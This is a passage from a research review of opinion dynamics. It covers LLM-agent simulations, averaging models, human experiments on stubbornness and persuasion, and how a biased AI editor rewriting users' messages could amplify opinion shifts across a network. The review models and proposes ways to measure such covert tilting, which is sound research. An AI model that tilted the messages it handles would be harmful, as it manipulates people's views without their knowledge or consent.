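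In the experiments and theory of *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), repeatedly processed text can also keep diverging or fall into a cycle instead of settling at a single point. Researchers often tell the models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", which *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns may artificially raise fidelity. Its replication of the telephone game therefore includes chains in which each of 15 agents is simply asked to relay the message.

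Chains are an incomplete model of public opinion because nobody in them has an opinion of their own. Everyone hears one person and repeats what that person said, as in a population with no stubbornness. On a platform, by contrast, most posts start with a person who still partly holds their earlier view. Perez and colleagues also measured properties of the text rather than the opinion it expressed. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to what opinion models need because human readers judge the text at the end of each chain, including how much they trust it.

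### Language models in the role of people

In agent simulations, a prompt gives each copy of a language model a persona and a starting opinion. These copies, or agents, exchange messages and then report their opinions, which a classifier or survey turns into numbers. The researcher doesn't have to choose an updating rule, because the language model determines how much each agent's opinion changes. An AI editor could also rewrite the agents' messages directly, without a fitted curve.

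In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early simulation of this kind. GPT-3.5 played ten people, including a 29-year-old marketing specialist who was a strong Republican. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and responded. They discussed 15 topics with known answers, each worded either as a true claim (global warming is real) or as a false one (global warming is a government conspiracy).

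The average opinion started at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.17 for false claims and rose to 0.63 for true ones. The spread of opinions shrank by more than half in both cases. Even when all ten agents began as firm believers in the conspiracy, their average fell from 1 to about 0.18.

One would expect these trajectories from an intermediary whose neutral point was close to the truth, but there was no intermediary. When Chuang and colleagues asked agents for their opinion ten times without letting them interact, those agents also tended to move towards the truth. The drift therefore came at least partly from the language model.

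When the agents were also told to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs, their opinions stayed apart. For false claims, the final spread of opinions was about twice as large as without the instruction, and for true claims it was as large as at the start. This agrees with the classical models, but the researcher is still choosing how open-minded the simulated people are, now through a written instruction instead of a numerical parameter.

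### Drift on questions without a right answer

Agents' opinions also drift when the question has no correct answer. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), 18 agents discussed how much funding to give "Thing A" when "Thing B" was competing for the money. A third initially favoured full funding, a third partial funding and a third no funding. After 90 conversations between random pairs, 97% of Llama 3 agents supported partial funding, while 91% of Mistral agents supported no funding or declined to name an amount.

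The same difference between models appears in larger networks. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) simulated 100 agents debating whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The agents started in two camps, "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", and the researchers varied the number of ties between the camps. After each debate, an agent could move one step on a seven-point scale.

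When all ties crossed between the camps, agents played by a small Llama model moved towards agreement, even when 90 of the 100 had started at "strongly disagree". They moved much less when ties existed only inside the camps. Agents played by a small Gemma model barely moved in any network until the researchers told them how their neighbours' opinions were distributed. Many then moved towards agreement too, if enough ties crossed between the camps.

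Llama's responses probably don't reflect a firm view about the ship. Cau and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language-model agents accept positive opinions more readily than negative ones, so the agents may just tend to say yes. In an opinion model, this tendency would look the same as a directional bias. Each network condition also used one generated network for all ten runs, so the reported variation doesn't include differences between networks.

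### Comparing models with and without discussion

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how much results depend on the choice of language model. Ten agents discussed electric vehicle subsidies for 20 rounds, with five repetitions for each of six models. After each round, the agents answered six survey questions, three worded for subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed with everything would score as neutral.

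In a control condition, the agents answered the same survey repeatedly but never discussed the issue. The next table compares the final spread of opinions, measured as a standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1. The spread started at 0.47.

| Language model | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
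| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |

The claude-opus-5 agents converged just as much without discussion (the control) as with it, so their convergence can't be attributed to discussion. The claude-sonnet-5 agents also converged, but less with discussion than without it.

When stronger personas committed agents to one side, every agent in all five models tested stayed on its side without discussion, but 40% of the claude-opus-5 agents ended on the other side with discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found a similar ranking of the models on a second issue, the four-day week, so the differences between models are not specific to electric vehicles. However, both issues are questions of economic policy. The control also removed both writing and reading statements, so it cannot separate their effects.

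### Fitting the averaging models to agents

If agents followed the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, researchers could estimate their stubbornness and correct for it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, tried to fit the rule to groups of five agents over 20 rounds. They chose a fictional topic, "What kind of person is Noah?", to keep the models' existing knowledge out of the discussion, and scored each message by its sentiment.

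They describe the agents' behaviour as largely consistent with the rule, except for Mistral Large. When one language model played all five agents, the average weight on starting opinions ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. These agents were therefore much more open to influence than a population with λ = 0.3.

The estimates are not very stable. When the group contained five different models, Mistral Large became the most stubborn member, with λ = 0.14, and the other four had values at or near zero. Each fit also estimates 25 free parameters from only 95 opinion changes.

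Without an AI intermediary, the Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps everyone within the range of the group's starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that agents from some language-model families stay within this range, but agents from others do not. The latter behave as if they had an anchor that differs from the opinion in their prompt, which can carry the group outside its original range. A biased intermediary with a neutral point outside that range would have the same effect.

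### Separating the intermediary from the simulated people

None of these agent simulations puts an AI editor between the agents. The group simulation by Grisold and Schneider includes an AI that agents can consult, but language models play both the people and the adviser. Grisold and Schneider warn that such simulations understate the differences between social groups, and that their findings are not direct evidence of how human groups would respond.

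If someone added an editor, the total drift would combine its bias with the agents' own biases. The following table, a new calculation, shows how misleading the total could be. It uses the standard AI with λ = 0.1 and an average starting opinion of 0.45. In the second and third rows, the agents also pull every message they read 2% of the way towards an opinion set by their language model's bias.

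| Agents' own leaning | Drift without the AI editor | Drift with the AI editor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.053 | +0.053 |
| Towards 0.80 | +0.053 | +0.092 | +0.039 |
| Towards 0.20 | −0.038 | +0.012 | +0.050 |

The editor is identical in all three rows, but the total drift varies from 0.012 to 0.092. Subtracting the drift from a run without the editor removes most of this variation. The correction is imperfect because the editor has less room to move agents that already lean towards 0.80.

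A suitable experiment would give the same agents the same starting opinions in four conditions:

1. The agents answer the survey repeatedly without any discussion.
2. They discuss the issue and read one another's messages unedited.
3. They discuss it while an AI editor tilts every message towards one side.
4. They discuss it while the same editor tilts every message equally far towards the other side.

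The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of discussion. This effect must be measured separately because discussion can do more than pass on existing leanings. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier work in which interaction between agents magnified, created or overturned individual biases, depending on group size.

The difference between the second and third conditions is the editor's total effect, some of which could come from clearer or more persuasive writing rather than from the tilt. Half the difference between the third and fourth conditions estimates the effect of the tilt alone, because any effect of rewriting that is the same in both directions cancels. The reversed editor is feasible, since adding one sentence about political views shifted gemma-3-12b-it's editing bias in either direction.

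The editor and the agents should also run on different language models, because agents may find edits more convincing when they share the editor's leanings. Repeating the experiment with several models as the agents would show how much the result depends on which model simulates the people. Wording the issue both for and against would offset any tendency of the agents to agree with the statement they are given.

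These controls would isolate the editor's effect on the agents, but the size of that effect would still depend on how easily the agents' opinions change. With the stubbornness that He and colleagues estimated for groups of identical agents, the standard AI's amplification factor would be about 4 for GPT-4o mini and 24 for Mistral Large.

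## How strongly people influence one another

In the simulations with language-model agents, how easily the simulated people change their minds depends largely on which language model is used. Experiments with humans can give more realistic values for stubbornness, λ, which must be below about one half for a population to amplify an AI's bias. Most estimates are above one half, but they come from experiments that measure opinions only before and after a single exchange or a short discussion. The largest effects that the averaging models predict depend on what people do over many rounds.

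### Stubbornness in small groups

Friedkin and Johnsen developed a method for estimating stubbornness along with their model. Members of a small group privately record their opinions, discuss the issue until their opinions settle, and record them again. Each person then divides 100 units among everyone in the group, including themselves, to show how much each member influenced their final opinion. These answers fill in the influence matrix W. Someone who keeps 60 units has a self-weight of 0.60, and the researchers use the same number as that person's λ. They can then predict everyone's final opinion from the starting opinions without fitting any parameters.

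In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) used this method with 30 groups of four students. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas, for 12 minutes on average. For each dilemma, the students had to say how confident they would need to be, from 0 to 100, to choose a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.87 for final opinions and 0.81 for changes of opinion.

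The average self-weight was about 0.64, more than twice the stubbornness of 0.3 in the main simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues. If everyone had a stubbornness (λ) of 0.64, the standard AI's amplification factor would be 0.56. If the AI altered only the messages people receive from others, the factor would be 0.20, because in this version of the model people also give 64% of their social attention to their own current opinion. In this version, where self-weight and stubbornness are equal, a population amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.38.

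The value of 0.64 may be too high. When the researchers predicted final opinions from both the model's prediction and the starting opinion, the starting opinion had a negative coefficient. The students had therefore moved further from their starting opinions than their self-weights implied. They may have underestimated how much the others influenced them.

Stubbornness also changed during the experiment. Students whose opinions had influenced the group more on earlier issues gave more weight to their own opinion on the next one, and more students became completely closed to influence. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* describes another experiment, in which people became more confident after seeing their partner change opinion.

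If this process continued, each group would approach a state with one completely closed member and three completely open ones, and its average λ would be only 0.25. If the open members divided their attention equally among the other three people, the standard AI's amplification factor would be 2.2. So the same students could dampen an AI's bias when they first meet and amplify it once they have a leader.

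### All-or-nothing influence

A later experiment suggests that people are often either completely open or completely closed. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Group dynamics on multidimensional object threat appraisals*, asked groups of three or four people to judge the threat from Russia, North Korea and the animals in nine pictures. One sample of 107 people and another of 108 made 3,882 judgements in total, each before and after discussion. The researchers calculated openness to influence, which is 1−λ, as

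openness = change in the person's opinion / (weighted average of the group's final opinions − the person's starting opinion)

Most of the values were 0 or 1. However, the researchers set openness to 0 for 1,558 judgements (40% of the total) because the formula has no answer when the weighted average equals the person's starting opinion. In some of these cases the person had reported that nobody influenced them, but in others the group may have come to share the person's opinion. The results therefore probably overstate how many people were completely closed.

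The model's predictions were almost exact (R² = 0.995) for people in groups where at least one member was not completely open. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers calculated openness from the same final opinions they then predicted. In groups where everyone was completely open, the predictions depended on the reported influence weights, and R² fell to 0.50.

If people really are either open or closed, the AI's effect depends on who talks to whom. In a well-mixed population where 64% of people are closed, the amplification factor is again 0.56. But open people who talk only to one another form a DeGroot population, with a factor of 50.

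The evidence for lasting stubbornness is mixed, because discussions in these experiments often ended in agreement. The groups judging threats reached complete consensus on all three aspects of an object in 72.5% of cases. In the dilemma experiment, 37% of discussions ended in disagreement. Stubbornness could explain these disagreements, but so could a DeGroot process that people stopped after 12 minutes.

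### Why one round of advice is not enough

Advice-taking experiments involve more people and a simpler task. A participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and may then revise their own. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found that people move roughly 40% of the way to the advice on average, which leaves about 60% of the weight on their own estimate. This seems to put them above the one-half threshold.

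This comparison is misleading because, in the first round, a person's own estimate is both their starting opinion and their current opinion. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the two they are giving weight to, and only weight on the starting opinion limits the AI's long-run effect. The next table applies the standard AI, which alters only what people receive from others, to four populations. Everyone in them gives 40% of their weight to others, so all four would look the same in an advice-taking experiment.

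| Weight on starting opinion (λ) | Weight on own current opinion | Shift after 1 round | Shift after 10 rounds | Long-run shift | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.350 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.66 |

A weight of 60% on one's own estimate is therefore compatible with anything from dampening to amplification by a factor of 50. Researchers could tell these populations apart by measuring the same people's opinions over many rounds. Some models of group discussion leave out the starting opinion. In *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, listeners move part of the way from their current estimate to each speaker's, so nothing draws them back to their starting opinion.

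Ignoring messages differs from stubbornness, in which people keep returning towards their starting opinions. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 15 datasets from experiments, social media, the US Congress and a prediction market. In three of them, which recorded people's positions on issues from 0 to 100, people did not change their position in 56% to 60% of responses. But if people ignored 60% of messages at random and averaged their opinions with the rest, without returning towards their starting opinions, they would still end up at the AI's neutral point, although it would take two and a half times as long.

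People respond more often to sources they trust more. Thompson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants knew how reliable each source was. They estimated that participants responded to 81% of the signals from sources that were right 80% of the time, and to 45% of those from sources that were right 20% of the time. This fits the earlier argument that an AI intermediary benefits from readers' trust in the sender.

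### Averaging or reasoning

The averaging models also assume that people combine opinions mechanically instead of working out what others know. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri tested this assumption in 2020 with villagers in southern India and university students in Mexico City. Each participant in a seven-person network received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true, then guessed repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. A Bayesian would realise that two neighbours might be repeating the same clue, while someone following the DeGroot rule would count it twice. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian.

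If the Bayesians could also correct perfectly for an AI's bias, a population like the students would match the earlier example in which half of the people corrected. In a population like the villagers, the standard AI with λ = 0.1 would shift the average by 0.049, slightly less than the 0.053 it would shift if nobody corrected. These estimates are optimistic because the participants knew how the experiment produced their clues.

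Experiments in which people share estimates over a network show that stubbornness can be related to how much people know. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group without social influence. In the decentralised networks, estimates became more accurate on average because people whose first answers were further from the truth revised them more. In the centralised networks, estimates moved towards that of the person in the middle, whether or not that person was right.

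In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the network's structure. Opinions about values may have no correct answer that makes some people more confident than others, so a population could lack the protection that these differences in confidence give against an AI's bias.

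### Whether distant opinions attract or repel

In averaging models, the most distant opinions pull people most strongly. In bounded-confidence models, distant opinions have no pull, and some other models assume that they repel people. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested for repulsion. People moved towards their partner's opinion even when it was far from their own or they disliked the partner. In the threat experiments, people moved away from the weighted average of their group in only 7 of 3,882 cases.

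Some evidence of repulsion comes from outside the laboratory. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while the change among Democrats was not statistically significant. The messages came from political figures and organisations, so people may respond differently to a friend who disagrees with them.

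People can also appear to repel one another when researchers don't know which messages each person read. Suppose Ann's opinion is 0.40 and her three friends' opinions are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.75. If she reads only the first friend's post, she might move to 0.38. This is closer to the post but further from her friends' average of 0.55, so a researcher who compared her with that average would conclude that her friends repelled her.

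Thompson and colleagues addressed this problem by fitting models in which each person responds to one source at a time and may ignore it. These additions improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by more than changing the shape of the response did. On 14 datasets, at least one rule for social influence predicted better than random change, and on nine of those the best rule had a response that was not proportional to distance. In the House and Senate data, influence fell at large distances, much as in a bounded-confidence model. The researchers had missed this pattern when they averaged over all of a politician's contacts.

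*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly found that machine forecasts had less influence on people whose own forecasts were further from the machine's. An AI intermediary's effect depends on how much a slight change in a message changes the reader's response. Suppose people move by 0.4 × distance × (1 − distance). They then move furthest in response to an opinion 0.5 away from their own, and less beyond that. If the AI made a message 0.007 more distant, the reader would move about 0.001 more if the original distance was 0.3, and about 0.001 less if it was 0.7. Under ordinary averaging with a weight of 0.4, the reader would move about 0.003 more at any distance.

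The AI's upward tilt could therefore backfire when supporters write to strong opponents, but still work among people who mostly agree. People hear more from those who agree with them, so the averaging models are probably a reasonable approximation when the AI's edits are slight.

### Why observational data rarely settle the matter

Friends' opinions are similar in most real networks, but influence is only one possible reason. People befriend others who already resemble them, a tendency called homophily, and friends also experience the same events. If two colleagues start to support import tariffs after their factory closes, one a month before the other, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first persuaded the second.

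Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that following people over time does not usually separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to befriend one another. An unmeasured trait can affect both whom people befriend and how their opinions later change. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how people on an instant-messaging network adopted a new service and found that homophily explained more than half of what had looked like contagion.

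An AI intermediary makes the problem harder because it can be a shared cause. If two friends use the same biased writing assistant and its suggestions change both their opinions, they will appear to have influenced each other even if neither reads the other's posts.

Real-world data also contain less evidence of social influence than the experiments do. On a dataset of political opinions from the Russian social network VKontakte, Thompson and colleagues found that no rule based on friends' opinions clearly improved on a random walk, in which opinions change without any social influence. On a dataset of replies to online posts, the improvement was only slight. They note that their method measures how well other people's opinions predict a change, not whether those opinions caused it.

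Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tried to predict changes in public opinion over time. They tested the Deffuant–Weisbuch and Hegselmann–Krause models, a model derived from experimental data and one that combines several psychological mechanisms. After fitting each model to early rounds of the European Social Survey, they used one round to predict the next. They measured success by

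explained variance = 1 − (the model's error / the error from predicting no change)

One study fitted opinion dynamics models to six series in which opinions had changed relatively strongly, including attitudes to immigration in the UK and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. Explained variance was close to zero for all six, and no model consistently predicted opinions better than assuming no change. The best-fitting parameters often removed almost all social influence, for example by setting the confidence bound near zero. On artificial data with enough change, the fitting method usually found parameters that reproduced the opinions.

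This is a serious failure for forecasting public opinion with these models, although the test did not include the Friedkin–Johnsen model. It does not show that people have little influence on one another. People who have discussed an issue for years may already have settled on their opinions, so further conversation would change little. A model of social influence would then correctly predict no change until something new happened, such as an election, a war or the arrival of an AI intermediary. Each survey also had different respondents, so the results could not show who had changed their mind.

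### How long persuasion lasts

Small influences on people's opinions can accumulate only if some of each remains when the next one arrives. The effects of political advertising often fade too soon for this. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised where and when advertisements ran in a campaign for governor of Texas. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect had largely disappeared within a week or two.

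Conversations can have longer-lasting effects. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 40% of the effect of talking to a chatbot about a political issue remained after a month.

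If 40% of each push's effect remains after four weeks and the effect fades at a steady rate, the total effect depends heavily on how often the pushes occur. The next table assumes that each push moves a person by 0.007 and that later pushes work as well as the first.

| Time between pushes | Share lost before the next push | Maximum total shift | Multiple of a single push |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3% | 0.217 | 31 |
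| One week | 20% | 0.034 | 4.9 |
| Four weeks | 60% | 0.012 | 1.7 |

Decay therefore limits accumulation but does not prevent it while the AI keeps handling messages. Daily pushes would probably accumulate less than the table suggests, because people who keep seeing similar arguments presumably respond less to each one. Röttger and colleagues measured the persuasion advantage of AI-assisted paragraphs immediately after a single reading.

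Shifts in opinion decay in a similar way in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If an AI has shifted everyone's opinion equally and then stops, the shift shrinks by a fraction λ each round. A loss of 20% a week would correspond to λ = 0.2 if people had one round of discussion a week, and a loss of 3% a day would correspond to λ = 0.03 if they had one round a day. But these calculations could overestimate λ, because in most persuasion experiments a person's friends have not received the same message, and talking to them may draw that person back toward their original opinion. If an AI had influenced the friends too, the shift might last longer.

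A large field experiment on a social news site shows that a small initial influence can grow. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the initial ratings of comments, according to the abstract reproduced by beSpacific. A positive initial rating made other users 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users corrected negative ratings instead of following them, and the herding also depended on the topic. However, the experiment measured public ratings of comments, and people can rate a comment higher without changing their minds about an issue.

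### The 2020 election experiments

The largest predictions of the averaging models seem hard to reconcile with experiments that Meta and academic researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They changed what users saw, or whether they used the platform at all:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months, for some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. In a separate experiment, they removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months.
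- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users.
- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid users to stop using Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, in an experiment with about 35,000 people.

The changes to the feeds greatly altered what people saw. The chronological feed, for instance, contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet none of the experiments found a significant effect on political polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight attitudes chosen in advance. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would be a shift of 0.03.

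These results are evidence that altering a person's feed does not cause large, rapid changes in opinion. They are less informative about an AI intermediary, for several reasons. The experiments changed which posts people saw, not how the posts expressed their writers' opinions. Most of the posts that people lost or gained did not favour one side overall, so the effects on different people could have cancelled out in the average. Opinions about the candidates in a presidential campaign were also probably harder to change than opinions about a less familiar issue would be.

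The main limitation is that the researchers assigned individuals, not whole networks, to each condition, so when a participant's feed changed, most of their friends' feeds did not. In the averaging models, much of an AI's effect comes from friends who have also changed their minds, and the experiment leaves this out. The following table compares the standard AI's long-run effect when everyone uses it with its effect on a single user whose friends don't.

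| Stubbornness (λ) | Shift if everyone uses the AI | Shift in a single user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

An experiment on individuals would measure similar effects for λ = 0 and λ = 0.3, although the shifts across the whole network differ by a factor of more than 20. With a standard deviation of 0.25, reliably detecting a shift of 0.006 would also take roughly 25,000 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier opinions. Running the experiment for longer would help only with the part of the effect that does not depend on friends.

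To measure how much an AI's bias spreads through conversation, researchers could randomly assign whole communities with few links between them to have the AI or not. They could also vary the share of AI users in each community and follow the people who don't use it. If the bias spreads, non-users' opinions should shift further towards it when more of their friends are users. The precision of the estimate would depend more on the number of communities than on the number of people, because opinions within a community change together.

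### Trials with AI in the conversation

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing an AI intermediary in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. They paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun regulation for online conversations. In some pairs, a language model suggested ways for one person to rephrase their messages more politely or show more understanding. That person could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The suggestions improved how people experienced the conversation but did not significantly change their opinions on gun policy. The researchers had designed the AI to preserve the writer's position, and each pair talked only once, so a tilt had little chance to appear or accumulate.

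*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a way to study how opinions spread over several rounds. Each network has 25 positions on a grid, filled by humans, AIs or a mixture, and participants don't know which of their neighbours are AIs. The AIs take part with their own answers, but researchers could adapt the method by placing an AI editor between the humans. They would also have to change the instructions, because participants are currently told to revise their answers to reflect what the people they have just observed would probably agree with. A revised answer may therefore show what someone expects others to accept rather than what they believe.
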